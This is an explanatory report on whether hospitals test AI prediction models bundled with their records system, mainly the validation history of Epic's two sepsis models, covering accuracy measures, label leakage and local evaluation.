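# AI bundled with dominant software platforms, and whether customers still test it

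## What is bundled AI, and what would it mean for a customer to test it?

Bundled AI is an AI model or feature that comes with a software platform the customer already runs. For example, a hospital's electronic health record (EHR) system may include a score for how likely each patient is to deteriorate, and an office worker's software may include a button that summarises long email threads. In both cases, the platform's vendor also supplies the AI, and the customer (the hospital, firm or public agency using the AI) never chose it as a separate product.

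AI that performs well in one organisation can perform badly in another, and usually only the customer has the data that would show the difference. It is an open question whether customers still check when the AI comes with the software. Most of the evidence comes from US hospitals.

### How the AI reaches the customer

In the simplest case, an administrator turns on a feature that came in an update, or finds that the vendor has already turned it on. Sometimes the vendor offers a model free or within the existing licence, so nobody has to approve new spending. In a cloud account, where the customer rents computing and storage, the AI is listed alongside the other services. A programmer can start sending it data the same day, and the cost is added to the monthly bill.

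An organisation that buys AI separately typically writes down what it needs, invites bids, tries a product or two, and signs a contract that may specify how accurate the product must be. These steps can be perfunctory, but each gives somebody an occasion to ask for figures, and bundled AI can go live without any of them. The customer did go through these steps when it chose the platform. Choosing an EHR is among the most important technology purchases a healthcare organisation makes, and often takes years, according to KLAS Research's *Uncertainty on Multiple Fronts Slowed EHR Purchases*. But a model that the vendor adds five years later was not part of that decision.

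Customers can decline bundled AI features. Diaz (2026), in *Memorial Health holds off on 50 Epic AI features*, reported that a health system in Savannah, Georgia, was holding off on 50 AI features from Epic, its EHR vendor, and planned to introduce AI gradually with clinical oversight. A hospital might manage a careful tender for one or two AI products a year, but hardly for 50.

Epic is the largest vendor of hospital records systems in the United States. It had 41.3% of the inpatient market in 2025, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026). KLAS figures reported in Fierce Healthcare's *Epic grows EHR footprint among small health systems* put Epic at 43.7% of acute care hospitals and 56.9% of hospital beds at the end of that year. Oracle Health was next, with 21.9% of hospitals. On either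 measure, a model that Epic ships can reach a very large share of American patients.

The range of uses has also grown. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analysed a 2025 survey of 2,203 hospitals and found that 81% used some AI and 66% had AI integrated with the EHR. Hospitals with any AI reported about nine of the sixteen uses listed, which ranged from predicting the course of an illness to drafting discharge summaries, scheduling and billing.

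Not all of this AI is bundled. Among hospitals that used AI, 75% had some from their EHR vendor and 88% had some from other companies. The source varies by use. Of hospitals that used AI to write patient-portal messages, 77% relied on the EHR vendor alone, while 83% of those with a patient-facing chatbot got it entirely from other sources. Richwine and colleagues found that hospitals with AI from their EHR vendor reported about 2.5 more uses than hospitals without it, after adjusting for size, finances and other characteristics. The survey was taken at one moment, so it cannot establish that bundling caused the extra uses, but if bundling did, it also gave those hospitals more to test.

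### The measures of accuracy

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, 50 of whom will develop a serious infection. A model gives each patient a risk score and raises an alert when the score is above the alert threshold the hospital has set. It raises 135 alerts, 40 of them for patients who go on to develop the infection.

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the model flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of the other patients whom the model correctly does not flag, here 855 of 950, or 90%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that are true cases, here 40 of 135, or about 30%. Ten infected patients will get no alert. The hospital could lower the threshold to catch some of them, but the nurse who answers the alerts would then get more false alarms.

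Vendors and researchers most often report a different number, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which does not depend on any threshold. It is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who will develop the infection than to a randomly chosen patient who will not. A model that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

The AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk. Calibration is how closely the predicted risks match what happens. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 in 100 of the patients it gives a 20% risk should fall ill. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its estimates by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged,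 but a woman at extreme risk would then appear safe. They conclude that no AUROC value is high enough by itself to make a model useful.

There is also no correct threshold for a vendor to ship. For the ovarian model, a common choice is 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary major operations for each malignant tumour that gets the right operation. In discussions that Van Calster and colleagues drew on, clinicians from different countries considered thresholds from 5% to 40% reasonable.

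All these measures suit models that predict yes or no. A drafted discharge summary has no score to rank, so testing one requires other methods.

### Why a good model can fail somewhere else

PPV depends heavily on the base rate, meaning how common the condition is. If the invented model is used at a second hospital, where only 10 patients in 1,000 will develop the infection, and keeps its 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, it raises 107 alerts, of which 8 are true. PPV drops from 30% to about 7%, even though the model hasn't changed.

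In practice, sensitivity and specificity also vary between patient populations. Epic sells an End-of-Life Care Index, which estimates the risk of death, and two groups of researchers tested it at the same threshold of 45. Patel and colleagues compared the results. Among patients with metastatic cancer at Stanford, the index had a sensitivity of 63% and a PPV of 38%. Among people aged 65 and over in the south-eastern United States, far fewer of whom died, it had a sensitivity of 23% and a PPV of 22%.

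Patient populations differ in more than their base rates of disease. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a study of ovarian cancer models at 17 centres in seven countries. At specialist oncology centres, 26% of patients had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% at the other centres, and every model ranked patients better at the oncology centres. A model has less information to tell patients apart when they closely resemble one another.

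A model's performance also depends on how staff record its inputs. In another ovarian study, the recorded share of patients on hormonal therapy ranged from about 0 to 20% depending on the examining clinician, because some clinicians asked more thoroughly than others and they disagreed on what counted as hormonal therapy. When a customer measures a model's inputs less precisely than the developer did, the model ranks patients less accurately and its risk estimates become too extreme, according to *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*.

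A model's predictions can also depend on local practices unrelated to the illness. Van Calster and colleagues cite a model that detected hip fractures on X-rays with an AUROC of 0.78. When its testers compared patients with and without fractures who were matched on traits such as age and weight, and on X-ray details such as the scanner model and the priority of the order, the AUROC fell to 0.52. Much of the model's apparent performance seems to have come from how the hospital had handled the patients.

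A test also depends on how the customer defines the outcome. Researchers who reviewed 27 studies of models for predicting delirium found about ten ways of diagnosing it, with checks ranging from one in total to several a day. As a result, the reported incidence varied widely. A customer that defines delirium differently from the vendor is using the model to predict an outcome it wasn't trained to predict.

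These differences appear between hospitals that run identical software. In one study that Patel and colleagues reviewed, the AUROC of Epic's Deterioration Index, which predicts transfer to intensive care or death, ranged from 0.72 to 0.85 across seven hospitals. In another, the AUROC of Epic's first sepsis model ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals.

### The forms of local evaluation

Local evaluation is any test a customer runs to see how the AI performs on the customer's own data, before or after the AI goes into use. Local validation is the part of local evaluation that measures accuracy on the customer's own cases before or at deployment. External validation is a broader term for a test on data from anywhere other than the places where the developer built the model, so a published external validation from another hospital is not a local validation.

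A customer can prepare for a test by reading the vendor's documents. A good model description covers the inputs, the outcome and the accuracy at the development sites, but it can't establish how accurate the model will be at a new site. For the Deterioration Index, Epic reported an AUROC of about 0.80, and Patel and colleagues found 0.79 when they pooled outside studies. For the End-of-Life Care Index, the corresponding figures were 0.89 and 0.76. A hospital could not have known from Epic's documents alone which of its two reported figures would hold up.

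The customer next validates the model on past data by running it on old cases with known outcomes and calculating the AUROC, the calibration, and the sensitivity and PPV at several thresholds. This is fairly quick and puts no patient at risk, but it takes many records. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of at least 100 to 200 cases in the rarer outcome group, so for a condition that affects 2% of patients the hospital needs 5,000 to 10,000 records. Old records can also make a model look better than it is, because a result entered a day late can look as if it had been available all along.

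In a silent trial, the model runs on live cases and the staff do not see its output. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) reports one at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, on a model that predicted from ultrasound images which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery. The model's AUROC was 0.90 on past data but 0.50 on live cases between August and December 2020, when it flagged every kidney at the chosen threshold. The new patients were younger, and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side, but adjusting for age and side barely helped. The main cause was that the training images were JPEG files and many of the live ones were not. Once the team saved the live images as JPEGs, the AUROC rose to 0.85.

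Probably no one could have found that fault by reading. But Kwong and colleagues could examine the model's inner workings because they had built it. A customer that got the same 0.50 from a bundled model might be able to do little more than switch it off and call the vendor.

*Artificial Intelligence, in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) recommends using silent trials not only to measure accuracy but also to choose thresholds and try out how the AI fits into daily work. Because nobody sees the alerts, these trials can't show whether staff would act on them or whether patients would be better off. The term is also used loosely. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) found 75 such evaluations published between 2015 and 2025. Nearly all reported the AUROC or similar figures, but far fewer checked the model's output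 against what clinicians at the site had established. No formal guidelines exist for running a silent trial, so a hospital that reports having done one may have tested the AI thoroughly or very little.

Customers also check whether error rates differ between groups, because a model that does well on average can still fail for one group. In a second silent trial, the Toronto team split its results by sex, side of the body, ultrasound machine and postal code. Sensitivity was above 90% wherever the team could calculate it. Specificity was 48% for infants with swelling on the left and 60% for those with swelling on the right. Small numbers make such checks less reliable. The 100% sensitivity for girls, for example, was based on six obstructed kidneys. Such checks also seem to be rare in published work. Xu, Veillard and Kong (2026), in *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, found explicit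 subgroup or equity analyses in 20 of 275 publications.

Monitoring means repeating the measurements after the model goes into use. The heart surgery model EuroSCORE shows that one good result may not last. Van Calster and colleagues report that at the start of a study covering 2001 to 2011 in Great Britain and Ireland, the model predicted that 5.6% of patients would die in hospital, and 4.1% did. By the end, it predicted 7.6%, and only 2.8% died. Its AUROC showed no steady decline, so a hospital that tracked only the AUROC would have missed the widening gap between predicted and actual deaths.

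Monitoring can make a useful model look worse than it is. If an alert leads staff to treat a patient in time and the illness never comes, the records will show a false alarm. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of AI in clinical use, found little direct evidence on how organisations monitor models or retire them.

Some vendors also offer local fine-tuning, which adjusts the model on the customer's past data. This may well improve accuracy, but it is not a test, so the customer still has to measure how the adjusted model performs.

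### The hypothesis

The hypothesis is that customers test AI less when it comes bundled with their platform than they would if they had bought it separately or built it themselves. A lower rate of testing among customers of bundled AI than among otherwise similar customers with AI from other sources would support this directly. Records of the same organisations testing less after they moved to bundled models would be stronger evidence. Equal or higher rates of testing would count against the hypothesis.

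The comparison is difficult because hospitals differ in their capacity to test AI. Richwine and colleagues found that hospitals were more likely to use AI if they had Epic, were large, belonged to a multi-hospital system or had high operating margins. Those hospitals probably also employ more analysts. They could therefore test their bundled AI more than a small independent hospital tests any AI, even if bundling had led them to test less than they otherwise would.

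A platform can also make testing easier, since the data and the model are already in one system. *What Epic is signaling for 2026*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that Epic has an open-source AI Trust and Assurance Suite for local validation and monitoring and plans to help customers use it. A hospital that runs the vendor's testing tool on its own patients' data is fully carrying out local evaluation. Heavy use of such tools would be good evidence against the hypothesis, but their availability alone is weak evidence.

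Calling the change "erosion" also assumes that customers tested AI before it was bundled. Xu and colleagues found that external validation and tests on new patients were uncommon in published research on health care AI, regardless of who supplied it, and that monitoring received little attention. Published research is a poor guide to what hospitals do in private. But if customers rarely tested the AI they bought separately, bundling may have changed less than the hypothesis supposes, and the lack of testing would need another explanation.

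## What happened when hospitals tested the sepsis model that came with their records system?

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. About 1.7 million American adults develop it each year and about 270,000 die, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*. Early antibiotics save lives, but doctors still miss cases because the first symptoms fit many other illnesses. Hospitals that ran Epic's records system could switch on a model that was already connected to their data and scored every inpatient's risk of sepsis. Epic has since replaced that first version, but it is probably the best-documented case of customers testing bundled AI.

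### How Epic built the model and how it spread

Epic built the Epic Sepsis Model from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. The model is a penalised logistic regression, which gives each input a fixed weight, adds up the weighted inputs and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100. The penalty keeps the weights small so that the formula does not fit the original hospitals' data too closely. Epic's director of nursing said in Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* that the model uses 50 inputs, including lab results, vital signs, past hospital visits and medication orders.

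In *Early Warning System for Timely Antibiotic Administration*, a talk to Ohio hospital staff, Tarabichi (2021) described how Epic decided which past patients had sepsis, and when it began, to train its model. A patient counted as septic if the record held a sepsis diagnosis plus either an order specific to sepsis or a completed nursing chart entry, and the model's target was a point six hours before that. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 and a PPV of 16% on its own data.

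Customers began using Epic's sepsis model in 2017. By mid-2021 it had 170 customers with hundreds of hospitals between them, according to company figures in Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short*. The model did not need a review by the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices. The researchers who later tested it in Michigan attributed its spread to loose federal rules and easy integration with the records system, in a passage included in the American Council on Science and Health's *Unregulated Algorithms in Healthcare*.

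One early customer published a test. *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019) examined 8,206 stays at five Colorado hospitals in 2017. One of the nine authors worked for Epic. The model's AUROC was 0.73, against 0.62 for the warning score the hospitals already used, and 44% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. That share looks high partly because 18% of the stays involved sepsis, according to the billing codes the team used.

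In the same paper, the model typically reached its alert threshold seven hours after staff had drawn blood for the first lactate test, which is often a sign that a doctor already suspects sepsis. Bennett and colleagues thought the delay might be partly because the model did not run in the emergency departments. Their result was public in February 2019. The first test without an Epic author appeared in June 2021, about four years after the first customers had started using the model.

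### The test at Michigan

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They studied 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, between December 2018 and October 2019.

The team counted a patient as septic if the case met the federal surveillance criteria, or if the patient had a sepsis diagnosis code and showed two signs of inflammation and one of organ failure within six hours. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or 7%. The model's AUROC was 0.63, well below Epic's range, and its calibration was poor.

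The AI Incident Database reproduces the counts at Michigan's alert threshold of 6. Per 1,000 stays, about 66 patients had sepsis. The model raised alerts on 181 patients, 22 with sepsis and 159 without, and missed the other 44 septic patients. Sensitivity was therefore 33% and PPV was 12%. Picking 181 patients at random would have caught about 12 of the 66, so the model beat chance, but not by much for a tool meant to find a deadly illness.

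Many of those 22 patients were already getting treatment. Across the whole study, the model flagged 183 septic patients who had not received antibiotics in time, or about 5 per 1,000 stays. An alert might have helped these patients most, but the hospital would have had to respond to 38 alerts to reach each one.

The 183 patients were 7% of all the septic patients, including those whom doctors treated promptly. Some accounts misreported this result. Pew, for example, said the model identified just 7% of the septic patients who had not received timely antibiotics. The model must have identified a higher share of that smaller group.

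### Epic's reply

Epic called the Michigan set-up hypothetical. According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company argued that a threshold of 6 would suit a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that ward doctors and nurses should use a higher one. It also said that staff might otherwise have missed the 183 patients. Epic also told Pew that the researchers had not calibrated the model to their own patients, had defined sepsis differently and had ignored two earlier studies.

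AUROC does not depend on the threshold a hospital picks, so the argument about thresholds does not explain the low score. A higher threshold would have spared staff some of the 159 false alarms, but it could only have reduced the number of septic patients flagged, which was already only 22 of 66. Michigan's operations committee had also chosen a threshold within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8.

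The 183 patients are a better point in Epic's favour. They come to about four a week over the study period, compared with roughly 150 alerts a week. A hospital with a dedicated team to answer alerts might consider that worthwhile, but one that sends every alert to a busy ward nurse probably would not, especially once the nurse has learned that seven out of eight are false.

The most fundamental dispute is over definitions. Karandeep Singh, who co-wrote the Michigan study, responded in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. He objected that hospitals bill for sepsis inconsistently, and that Epic had dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model trained this way learns to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognise, at about the time they recognise it. Singh did not say Epic had miscalculated.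 Its figures of 0.76 to 0.83 may well have been accurate by its own definition, but that definition did not match well with what a hospital needs to know.

Epic also told Tech Brew (2021) that the test lacked "the required validation, analysis, and tuning that organizations need to do before deployment." By that account, Epic's accuracy figure holds only if each customer does this work first. But customers could tune little in the first version besides the threshold, because the weights were the same everywhere. Nothing in the published record shows that Epic checked whether its 170 customers had done the validation it described as required.

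### Why antibiotic orders make the model look better

Suppose a doctor examines a feverish patient at 10:00, suspects sepsis, and orders blood cultures and an antibiotic. At 10:20 the model recalculates. One of its inputs is medication orders, and patients with new antibiotic orders have sepsis more often than others, so the score jumps and an alert goes out. At 11:00 the patient's test results meet the formal definition of sepsis. An analyst who later compares the time of the alert with the time of the results will record a correct prediction, 40 minutes early, even though the doctor already suspected sepsis and learned nothing from the alert.

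Researchers call this label leakage, meaning that the inputs contain information about the answer. The model's prediction partly repeats the doctor's conclusion, so its AUROC can be high even if it never finds a patient whom the staff have overlooked.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, examined 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan between 2018 and 2020, of which 4.9% involved sepsis. They recorded when clinicians first ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. In 85% of the septic stays, clinicians placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the definition of sepsis. They typically ordered antibiotics 55 minutes before that point.

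The team then calculated the model's accuracy three times, each time discarding more of the later scores.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis definition | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the definition and before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The result in the first row looks good, but it includes scores from after the patient was already septic. The second row is close to Wong and colleagues' result. In the third row, which is nearest to what a doctor wants from an early warning, the model did no better than chance.

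A comparison by Kamran and colleagues suggests that leakage explains only part of the sepsis model's fall in AUROC from 0.62 to 0.47. They built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. Early in a stay there is less data of every kind, which hurts any model. By rough subtraction, about 0.09 of the sepsis model's 0.15 drop has nothing to do with using doctors' orders.

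The counting method probably also contributed to the 0.47. It used the highest score from each stay before a cut-off. For a patient with no sepsis and no relevant orders, the cut-off was discharge, often days after admission, while half of the septic patients met the definition within five hours of admission. A longer period gives the score more chances to spike, so the method tends to produce higher scores for patients without sepsis. The 0.87 is biased the other way, because septic patients stayed about three times as long as the others. I would therefore not read much into 0.47 being below 0.50.

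Whatever the mixture of causes, the model did not work as an early warning at Michigan, because its scores were of little use before clinicians had acted. The Colorado finding about lactate tests is consistent with this, as is a survey of 153 clinicians in *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*. Working from descriptions of eight real cases, the clinicians recommended starting antibiotics an average of seven hours before the patient met a standard definition of sepsis, so a model can flag a patient several hours before that point and still be later than clinicians would start treatment.

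Epic seems to have accepted part of the criticism. It later redesigned the model to rely less on antibiotic orders and use a more common definition of sepsis onset, according to company documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*.

### Nine hospitals in one network

Wong and Kamran studied the same hospital system over overlapping dates, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The model might have performed unusually badly in Michigan. In *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance*, Lyons, Hofford and colleagues (2023) tested it on more than 800,000 encounters at nine networked hospitals between January 2020 and June 2022 and found AUROCs ranging from 0.54 to 0.72.

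The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients. It suggests that sepsis is harder to pick out among people who are already very sick. The figures for each hospital, which Patel and colleagues obtained for their review of Epic's tools, fit the link with sepsis rates fairly well at the extremes. The AUROC was 0.54 and 0.56 at the two hospitals where 12% of encounters involved sepsis, and 0.72 at the two where the rate was below 5%. The pattern is loose in between, where one hospital with a rate of 6.5% got 0.60 and another with 8.2% got 0.70.

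The two hospitals where the model performed worst accounted for 41% of encounters. If the network had tested the model only at one of the better sites and then switched it on everywhere, a large share of its patients would have had sepsis scores barely better than guessing. Even at the best sites, the model performed below Epic's range.

A hospital's results can also change quickly. Piatek reported in *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that sepsis alerts jumped at 24 hospitals in four large health systems when COVID-19 arrived, although the hospitals had fewer patients because they had cancelled planned surgery. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work in which the model ranked patients about equally well whether or not they had COVID-19, despite the large difference in alerts. As with EuroSCORE, a hospital tracking only the AUROC would have missed the change.

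### How Epic's other models did

The sepsis model may have been an exception among Epic's products. For a review published in March 2026, Patel and colleagues searched for every peer-reviewed outside test of an Epic prediction model between 2018 and August 2025. They found 22 studies covering about 2.3 million patients. When a model had more than one study, they pooled the results into an average. The brackets below give the 95% confidence interval, a range that allows for chance variation.

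| Model | Outside studies | AUROC in outside studies | AUROC reported by Epic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration | 7 | 0.79 (0.76–0.80) | 0.80 (0.75–0.84) |
| Sepsis, first version | 3 | 0.65 (0.61–0.70) | 0.76–0.83 |
| Unplanned readmission | 5 | 0.70 (0.68–0.73) | 0.73 (0.73–0.74) |
| End of life | 3 | 0.76 (0.67–0.83) | 0.89 (0.89–0.90) |
| Missed appointments | 2 | 0.62 (0.54–0.68) | 0.77 |
| Admission from the emergency department | 1 | 0.84 | none given |
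| Death in intensive care | 1 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

Epic's figure held up for the model that predicts deterioration and nearly held up for the one that predicts death in intensive care, but a single study at the Mayo Clinic is thin support. Patel and colleagues list the sepsis, readmission and end-of-life models as falling short. I think some of these three are more concerning than others.

The readmission gap is small, and unusual patients account for some of it. Among general inpatients at three Duke hospitals, the AUROC was 0.72 to 0.76, which equals or exceeds Epic's figure. The pooled results also cover a Swiss hospital, a group of cancer patients, and 467 people receiving antibiotics at home, for whom the model did about as well as chance (0.51). Two of the three studies of the end-of-life model covered only cancer patients, but the third covered more than 215,000 older adults and found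 an AUROC of 0.82, still clearly below Epic's 0.89. The sepsis gap is the hardest to attribute to unusual patients, because all of the sepsis studies looked at ordinary inpatients, the people the model was meant for.

A model can match the vendor's AUROC and still miss many cases and raise mostly false alerts. In the Yale New Haven study, the deterioration model had an overall AUROC of 0.80, but at one of the thresholds tested it caught half of the deteriorations and only 6% of its alerts were correct. At a stricter threshold, 14% of alerts were correct, but the model caught only 24% of deteriorations.

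The pooled averages also have weaknesses. For all five pooled models, at least 93% of the variation between results reflected real differences between sites and studies rather than chance, so the average is a poor forecast for any particular hospital. The sepsis pool counts some Michigan patients twice, because it includes both Wong and Kamran, and it leaves out the 0.73 from Colorado. Patel and colleagues worry that unfavourable studies go unpublished, which would make the averages too high. It is also plausible that the averages are too low, since the failure of a widely used model is an attractive finding for a journal.

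According to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, Epic responded that the studies mostly covered first-generation models and that the advice to validate locally matched its own guidance. Both points are fair, but hospitals used those first-generation models on patients for years.

### Can a weak score still help patients?

The review excluded studies of what happened to patients after hospitals acted on the alerts. It therefore left out the strongest evidence in the model's favour, which comes from MetroHealth, a teaching hospital system in Cleveland that treats many poor and uninsured patients.

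MetroHealth first ran the model silently in its emergency department for nine months. Tarabichi's slides report a sensitivity of 89.5%, a specificity of 68.4% and a PPV of 27% at a threshold of 5 for identifying patients with a suspected infection who went on to die or spend three days in intensive care. These numbers look far better than Michigan's, but the test was easier because an infection counted as "suspected" only if clinicians had ordered both cultures and antibiotics, which meant the staff had already found these patients. The alert came before the antibiotics 54% of the time, a more useful finding because it showed some room to speed up treatment.

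The hospital then ran a randomised trial. *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration* (Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reports on 598 emergency patients who triggered the model between August and December 2019. For 285 of them, the system displayed a flag on the department's patient board and notified a pharmacist. For the other 313, it recorded the alert without showing it to anyone.

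Patients in the alert group got antibiotics a median of 2.3 hours after arrival, compared with 3.0 hours in the control group. Over the following 28 days, they spent a median of 24.1 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5. Both differences were statistically significant. The alerts did not lead doctors to give antibiotics or fluids to more people, which had been one of the main fears.

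Deaths in hospital were also lower, at 4.6% (13 patients) against 8.0% (25 patients), but chance could explain the difference (p = 0.086). Chance could also explain the difference in length of stay. Epic's director of nursing nevertheless told Healthcare IT News that the patients "had a shorter length of stay and lived longer." The trial supports an improvement in the combined measure of days alive and out of hospital, but does not establish either of her claims separately.

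The model ranks patients poorly, but it may still help. In Contagion's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* (2021), Tarabichi argues that validation studies measure how well the model performs, when the question should be whether a physician does better with it. An alert that repeats a doctor's suspicion has no value as a prediction, but it can still get a patient moved up the queue.

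The slides support this, showing that the time between the doctor's antibiotic order and the first dose fell from 0.7 to 0.4 hours. By then the doctor had already decided to treat, so better prediction cannot have produced that part of the gain. It most likely came from the pharmacist, who knew to prepare the drug. The trial tested the model and the pharmacist together, and no group got pharmacist notifications from a simpler trigger, such as a checklist of vital signs, which might have worked equally well.

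Other emergency departments may not get the same benefit. Daniel Burgin and colleagues found that the model made little difference to how soon septic patients got antibiotics at a Louisiana hospital, according to The Hospitalist (2022). Their study covered just over 200 patients and is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. But the trial that found a benefit was also small, with 598 patients at one hospital, so it is only limited evidence against their finding.

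I think the Michigan results are good evidence that the model was poor at detecting unrecognised sepsis, and the Cleveland trial is decent evidence that one hospital used it to treat patients faster. That hospital had measured the alerts for nine months, restricted the model to one department, involved its pharmacists and kept a control group. A customer that simply switched the model on has no particular reason to expect the same result.

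### Who did the testing

Almost all of the published tests come from academic medical centres. The University of Michigan accounts for five of the 22 studies in the review, and most of the rest come from places like Duke, Stanford, Yale and the Mayo Clinic. One of the few exceptions is JPS Health Network in Texas, which tested the missed-appointments model. Singh was an author of all three sepsis studies in the pool, which together cover only Michigan and the nine networked hospitals, out of the hundreds that used the model.

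The published results could mislead a community hospital in either direction, and they aren't enough to tell which. Academic centres treat sicker patients, and Lyons and colleagues suggested that the model might be most useful at hospitals with less severe cases. A small hospital might therefore have got 0.72 or better, and dropped a helpful tool because of the poor results from Michigan. Or its staff might have recorded vital signs less often, or ordered antibiotics in a different pattern, and got a worse result.

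Most hospitals would have had enough cases to test the model themselves. The rule of thumb is 100 to 200 cases, which a hospital where 5% of stays involve sepsis would find in the records of 2,000 to 4,000 stays. Michigan also had a research group that could extract the scores, define sepsis independently of the vendor and notice when the orders came in. An editorial published with the Wong study, as summarised by Fierce Healthcare, urged health systems to support data scientists for this work as they support clinicians who adapt national guidelines to local patients.

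Some other customers surely ran tests and never published them. Unpublished tests protect the hospitals that run them but don't help later customers. MetroHealth's silent run might also have stayed internal if the hospital had not followed it with a trial.

Waiting for someone else to publish a study is also slow. The last patients in the Wong study left hospital in 2019, and the results came out in 2021. Kamran and colleagues published in February 2024, using data that ended in 2020. Epic had already released a second version of the model in November 2022, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, so the clearest account of what was wrong with the first version came out more than a year after its replacement.

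## Did the improved sepsis model remove the need for local testing?

The second version of Epic's sepsis model, released in 2022, is clearly better than the first, and hospitals can train it on their own records. They still need to test it locally, and in one way the need has grown. Version 1 used the same formula at every hospital, but a hospital that trains version 2 gets a model that no other hospital has tested.

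### What Epic changed

Version 1 gave each input a fixed weight, so a fast heart rate counted equally in every patient. Version 2 uses gradient-boosted trees. A decision tree sorts patients with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether their temperature is above 38°C. Gradient boosting builds many small trees one after another, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. With these trees, a fast heart rate can count for more in a patient who also has low blood pressure. Epic chose the model's 66 inputs from 900 candidates, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026).

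Epic also changed what the model predicts. Version 2 is trained to predict Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition from 2016. A patient meets it when clinicians suspect an infection and the patient's organ failure score rises by at least two points. This addressed the complaint that Epic's old definition relied on billing codes, but only partly addressed the complaint that it depended on what clinicians did. Software identifies a suspected infection by checking the record for a culture and antibiotics, so a septic patient whom nobody treated still counts as not having sepsis.

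The third change was local fine-tuning, which Epic calls localisation. In company documents that STAT obtained, Epic recommends training the model on a hospital's own data before clinical use. Patel and colleagues report that Epic advises using at least 35,000 hospital or emergency encounters. A hospital can also run the "global" version without local fine-tuning.

### How a hospital localises the model

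*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes how Mass General Brigham, a network of nine hospitals in Massachusetts, trained and tested the model. Epic set the model type, inputs and training settings. Hospital staff then matched each input to its location in their own records and trained the model on about 250,000 adult encounters from January to May 2023, using the Sepsis-3 definition. From March to August 2024, they ran it silently on new patients, and it produced a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes.

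It is easy to overlook the step of matching the model's inputs to a hospital's data fields. If a hospital connects an input to the wrong field, the error exists only at that hospital, so studies done elsewhere can't reveal it.

Small hospitals may struggle to supply enough data. Mass General Brigham's two smallest sites, both critical access hospitals, together had 11,215 encounters in five and a half months. At that rate, each would need about three years to reach 35,000 encounters on its own. These two could use data from the rest of the network, but an independent hospital of that size would have to train on old records or use the global version.

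It is unclear how much localisation improves the model. The localised model had an AUROC of 0.89 at Mass General Brigham. Tuttle and colleagues ran the global version silently at Tufts Medicine, a three-hospital network also in the Boston area, and got 0.86. The patients and methods differed, and neither team ran both versions on the same patients.

### Results at four health systems

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test, covering 227,091 encounters at the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University, Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, and MetroHealth. Each health system had localised version 2 and then begun using it for live alerts, while version 1 kept scoring the same patients in the background. Several of the authors had earlier published unfavourable tests of version 1,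 which makes their finding that version 2 improved on it more credible.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that flags 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of a blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |

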